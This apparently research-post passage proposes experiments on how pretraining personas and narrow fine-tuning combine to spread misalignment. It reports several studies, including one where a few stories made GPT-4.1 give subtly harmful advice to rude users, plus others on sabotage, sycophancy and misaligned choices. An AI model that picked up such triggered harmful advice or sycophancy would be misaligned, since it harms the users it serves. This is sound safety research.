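They pretrain a model on each corpus and turn both into ordinary assistants. Then they fine-tune both on the same 500 replies, which measure time in candles but never mention food or either character. Finally, they ask the models what to eat. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

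| Model | Pears, before and after fine-tuning | Turnips, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 3%, then 40% | 2%, then 6% |
| Corpus 2 | 3%, then 12% | 2%, then 30% |

The models recommend pears more often overall, perhaps because more people like them. But after fine-tuning, the first model recommends pears 28 points more often than the second, and the second recommends turnips 24 points more often than the first. The average, 26 points, measures the effect of the bundle. Similarity of meaning can't explain this effect because, outside the passages about Velk, candles are no more related to pears in one corpus than in the other.

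The hybrid account predicts that this crossover will appear only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning form of the concentrated account predicts that both models will change in the same way, because they were fine-tuned on the same 500 examples. The strict diffuse account predicts that the models will recommend each food about equally often, because pears and turnips are equally common in both corpora. The hybrid account would fail this test if both models could imitate Velk correctly when asked, but showed no crossover after training on candles.

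As one control, fine-tuning on heartbeats should reverse the result. As another, a third corpus should contain the same four traits in random combinations, so that no character has a stable bundle. Fine-tuning on candles should then favour neither food. The researchers should also vary the number of passages, perhaps from ten to 100,000. If ten passages produced the full effect, the model would have learned the bundle from only a few documents, even though a separate dataset selected it.

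A stricter version would never put both traits in the same passage. One passage would mention Velk and candles, another Velk and pears. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work by Treutlein and colleagues in which models inferred a concept from examples that each gave only part of it, so a model might be able to connect the two traits. If candles still led to pears, the connection would have to run through Velk. That would be better evidence that the model had learned a character than a link between words that appear side by side.

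Hahm and colleagues' rubber duck experiment is close to this design, but they added their documents after pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also uses arbitrary traits, to test which characters an assistant copies. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on short stories about people. In one set, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant copied the helpful characters more often. When a system prompt made it unhelpful, it copied the unhelpful characters instead. The pattern also appeared in base models.

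A small number of stories could teach harmful behaviour this way. In one dataset of 6,000 stories, 100 featured a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on only harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

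These results support the idea that traits are linked, since being helpful was enough to make the assistant pick up an unrelated habit. They fit less well with the idea that some documents build a repertoire of personas and separate data selects from it, because the same stories introduced the habit and changed the assistant's behaviour, even though none of them was about an AI. *Story Imprinting* suggests that this result may conflict with the persona selection model. Links between traits could explain it, because the assistant was already helpful and the stories connect helpfulness with bees. In the main experiments, though, the model wrote each story as a reply to a user, so it may have learned partly from its own role as the narrator.

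The study by Minder and colleagues is the largest attempt to put a synthetic character into pretraining from the start. Their model-written reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in 51 million documents, but made up only 0.55% of the training text. Short passages like these would be a practical way to scatter Velk and Ondra through a corpus. However, each reflection followed a special marker that also precedes the assistant's replies in later training, so pretraining had already linked the persona to the assistant. A test of selection should instead introduce its characters in ordinary prose, so that only the selecting data links them to the assistant.

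### Predicting which traits will rise

If fine-tuning on trait A selects characters who have A, the traits that rise should be the ones the base model already expects in such characters. Researchers could measure this expectation before any fine-tuning. They would give the base model passages about a person who shows A, let it continue them, and count how often the person also shows B. The strength of the expectation is:

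lift(A → B) = log-odds of B given A − log-odds of B with no information about A

Suppose a base model makes 5% of ordinary characters insult their colleagues, but 30% of characters who sabotage their colleagues' work. The lift is then 2.1 in log-odds. If dangerous cooking advice rises only from 5% to 8%, its lift is 0.5. Fine-tuning on sabotage should therefore increase the log-odds of insults more than those of dangerous cooking advice. With 30 traits, there are 870 ordered pairs on which to check this kind of prediction.

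Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using activations instead of continuations. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and represented each by the difference in activations between responses that support it and responses that oppose it. They then trained four base models, from the Olmo and Qwen families, on one value at a time and measured how the training shifted each of the other values in dilemmas where two values conflict.

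The best of these internal measures correlated at 0.45 with the shifts, while the similarity between written descriptions of the values correlated at only 0.05. A model's own representations therefore predict which traits move together much better than written descriptions do. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Two values may also have similar representations even if the model doesn't predict that they occur in the same person, so this result supports the prediction about lift only indirectly.

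Another limitation of cosine similarity is that it is the same in both directions, while training on A might raise B more than training on B raises A. Liu and colleagues estimated that a perfect symmetric measure would reach a correlation of 0.89. But even a matrix with no symmetry would give about 0.71 on that calculation, because each entry is compared with an average that includes itself. Lift can differ between the two directions, so it might predict better.

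In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted how far a behaviour spreads between system prompts. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, such as sycophancy and mentioning goblins, each under 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed more confined to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

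They also changed the distance to see whether the spread changed with it. Using unrelated web text, they trained the model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. The gap in sycophancy between that prompt and others then fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. But aligning two other prompts also reduced the gap, to 16.9 points, so some of the fall was not specific to the playful prompt. A similar intervention would strengthen the test of lift. Researchers could add documents that make A and B occur together more often in the same characters, check that the lift rises, and see whether fine-tuning on A now brings out more of B.

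Any test should include the rival measure from Li and colleagues, the distance between a question and the training data. They have extended it from a distance to a direction, which still predicts harmful answers when they paraphrase the questions or add random tokens. The predictions from distance and lift differ most clearly when one question can reveal several traits. The distance is then the same for every trait, so it can't predict which will rise more, whereas lift ranks them. If lift ranked the traits no better than their general frequency or similarity of meaning did, that would be strong evidence against the hybrid account.

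### The same selecting data in different base models

If the corpus matters, the same selecting data should have different effects on base models that have read different things. At first sight, Mukherjee and colleagues found the opposite in the five models they fine-tuned on unsafe or sycophantic answers. Although the models came from four different families, the rate of a trait on a new subject followed roughly the same line in all of them:

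Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy.

One explanation is that the fine-tuning data determines the outcome and the corpus hardly matters; another is that the developers all trained on similar web text. Liu and colleagues' results somewhat favour the second, because the patterns of similarity between values had an average correlation of 0.84 across their models. Models that have learned the same links between traits should behave alike on the hybrid account too, so comparing existing model families is a weak test.

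A better experiment could use the line. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along it, reducing the trait on both subjects. The hybrid account predicts that a model pretrained without the persona's material would fall below the line, because it would learn the narrow behaviour as well as any other model but generalise it less to other subjects. Some exceptions already need explaining. When models were trained on dangerous sports advice and tested on medical questions, β was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. OLMo's corpus is public, but nobody predicted this result from it.

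In a crossed design, researchers would pretrain one model on a corpus without nineteenth-century writing and a second on a corpus without sports commentary. They would then fine-tune separate copies of each model on archaic bird names and on cooking instructions in a commentator's style. If the hybrid account is right, the bird names should make only the second model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, and the cooking instructions should bring out a commentator's other habits only in the first. Filtering could not produce both results just by making one model worse at generalising. The hybrid account would be wrong if each dataset had the same broad effect in both models and the filtered personas really were missing.

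A simpler version of this test could use Tice and colleagues' models. The small dataset used to select a persona would have to point specifically to a fictional rogue AI, because the models differ in their training material about that persona.

### Retraining without the selecting data

The last test is to retrain the assistant without the data thought to have selected the persona, then compare the two versions. If the hybrid account is right, the retrained version should lose the disposition but still be able to play the character on request. If it kept the disposition, that data would not be what selected the persona. If it could no longer play the character under any prompt, the data would have created the persona.

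For insecure code, half of this test is trivial, because the model without the selecting data is the original assistant. The other half, showing that the ability stays, requires more care because it means showing that two models do not differ. If both can portray a villain convincingly in 80% of attempts, showing with reasonable confidence that they differ by less than 5 points would take about 1,400 attempts from each. The prompts should also ask for the villain's views on several subjects, not just a name.

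The test is more informative for traits that come from ordinary post-training, where nobody knows which examples matter. Researchers could filter the post-training data by estimated influence and retrain, as Paulo and colleagues did with harmful advice. Further training on good answers is no substitute, because the model would still have learned from the original data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a few hundred examples restored alignment, which shows that a later dataset can override an earlier one.

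This test can count against the diffuse account and the idea that the dataset created the persona, but it can't rule out the fine-tuning form of the concentrated account, which also predicts that the examples matter.

### Costs and open checkpoints

Pretraining takes the most compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, Minder and colleagues' smaller setup, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, would need about 900 hours on the same hardware. The table uses these two figures and assumes three runs for each corpus.

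| Experiment | Corpora | Pretraining runs | H100 hours, smaller models | H100 hours, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a persona | 2 | 6 | 5,400 | 120,000 |
| Removal in steps | 5 | 15 | 13,500 | 300,000 |
| Swapped characters, with a random control | 3 | 9 | 8,100 | 180,000 |
| Crossed corpora | 2 | 6 | 5,400 | 120,000 |
| Predicting traits from lift | Existing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
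| Retraining without the selecting data | Existing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated runs are necessary because two models can differ by chance. If misalignment rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, an interaction estimated from one run per condition has a standard error of 10 points. Three runs per condition reduce it to about 6 points. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, but an experiment can still require many runs. Liu and colleagues' experiment involved 460 separate fine-tuned models.

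Experiments are easier to repeat with smaller models, but those models may not show the effect. In Minder and colleagues' study, putting the persona into pretraining from the start led to better choices in moral dilemmas than adding it at the end. The advantage was about 4 points for the smaller models and 19 for the larger ones. A negative result from a small model would therefore be weak evidence against the hybrid account.

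Researchers can run some of the tests on open models without new pretraining. They can measure lift in an open base model and then fine-tune it. Tice et al. and Minder et al. have also released their models, so others can use new selecting data to fine-tune base models whose corpora differ in known ways. Most commercial open-weight models can't be used this way because their developers haven't published the corpus.

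Researchers could also add invented characters to an existing base model. Tice and colleagues continued training a finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. At the training speed of their full runs, a billion tokens would take under 40 H100 hours, and generating about a billion synthetic tokens cost them roughly $500. But adding documents late may not always work. Minder and colleagues' models made no better choices in moral dilemmas when the reflections came only at the end.

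Late additions can't show what happens when a model has never read about a persona, but early checkpoints partly can. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that OLMo-3's direction for evil formed long before its direction for humour. Researchers could therefore fine-tune one copy of an early checkpoint on narrow examples of malice and another copy on narrow examples of joking. The hybrid account predicts that the malice would spread further. Using the same checkpoint controls for the model's general lack of skill, but jokes may be harder to generalise for other reasons, so researchers should repeat the comparison at later checkpoints.

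### What each test leaves open

No single experiment here tests every part of the hybrid account. The comparison with and without a persona can show that two ingredients are necessary, but not whether the persona came from many documents or a few. Removing material in steps addresses that question, but only if researchers can find the material. The experiment with swapped characters avoids this difficulty, but it shows only that models can learn and select bundles when someone supplies them, not that insecure code works in the same way. Measuring lift could help to settle that, because lift applies to traits that models learned from real text.

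Negative results are also ambiguous. If a filtered model becomes broadly misaligned, the hybrid account could be false, or the filter could have missed some villains. If swapped characters produce no crossover, the model might not have learned the characters well enough. Each experiment needs a separate check that the manipulation worked. Researchers should run that check before they look at the main result, because afterward they may be tempted to question the filter only if the result is unwelcome.

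It makes sense to start with lift and the retraining test, which need no new pretraining, and then run the swapped-character experiment on small models. The removal experiment would best come last, because it takes the most compute and would be much easier to interpret after the others had identified a persona that reliably spreads.

### Naming the persona in advance

All of these tests can fail to tell the accounts apart if defenders of the hybrid account choose the persona after seeing the results. A saboteur, a liar and a decent programmer who is bad at security could each explain a different outcome of training on insecure code. Each explanation may be true, but the hybrid account would then fit the results without having predicted them.

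The more personas there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one will fit the results by chance. Suppose someone can think of 20 plausible personas for a dataset, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting a pattern of results that has nothing to do with personas. The chance that at least one fits is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model pretrained on human writing can draw on far more than 20 personas.

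To prevent this, researchers can publish their predictions before fine-tuning. For each dataset, they should name the persona, the traits that should rise and the traits that should stay the same. These predictions should come from a fixed procedure, such as measuring lift in the base model, or from people who have read the training examples but don't know the results. If there are ten traits and the researchers predict which five will rise most, they have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right by guessing. They should also state how large an effect would count and which failed checks would make a run invalid.

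Nadaf set a threshold before spreading bad data over several subjects, and the result shows why it helps to set one in advance. Without it, the small difference Nadaf found would have been easy to report as a success, because it was in the predicted direction.

The method from *Story Imprinting* might let researchers identify a selected persona independently of the behaviour they want to explain. After fine-tuning a model on insecure code, they could train copies of it on stories in which saboteurs talk about bees and careless programmers talk about crows, then train other copies on stories with the two habits swapped. If assistants mainly copy characters they resemble, the habit the model picks up would indicate which kind of person it now resembles. Researchers could commit to that answer, use the hybrid account to predict the model's honesty, politics and attitude to users from the identified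 character, and then test those predictions. Nobody seems to have tried this on a misaligned model, and the extra training might itself change the persona.
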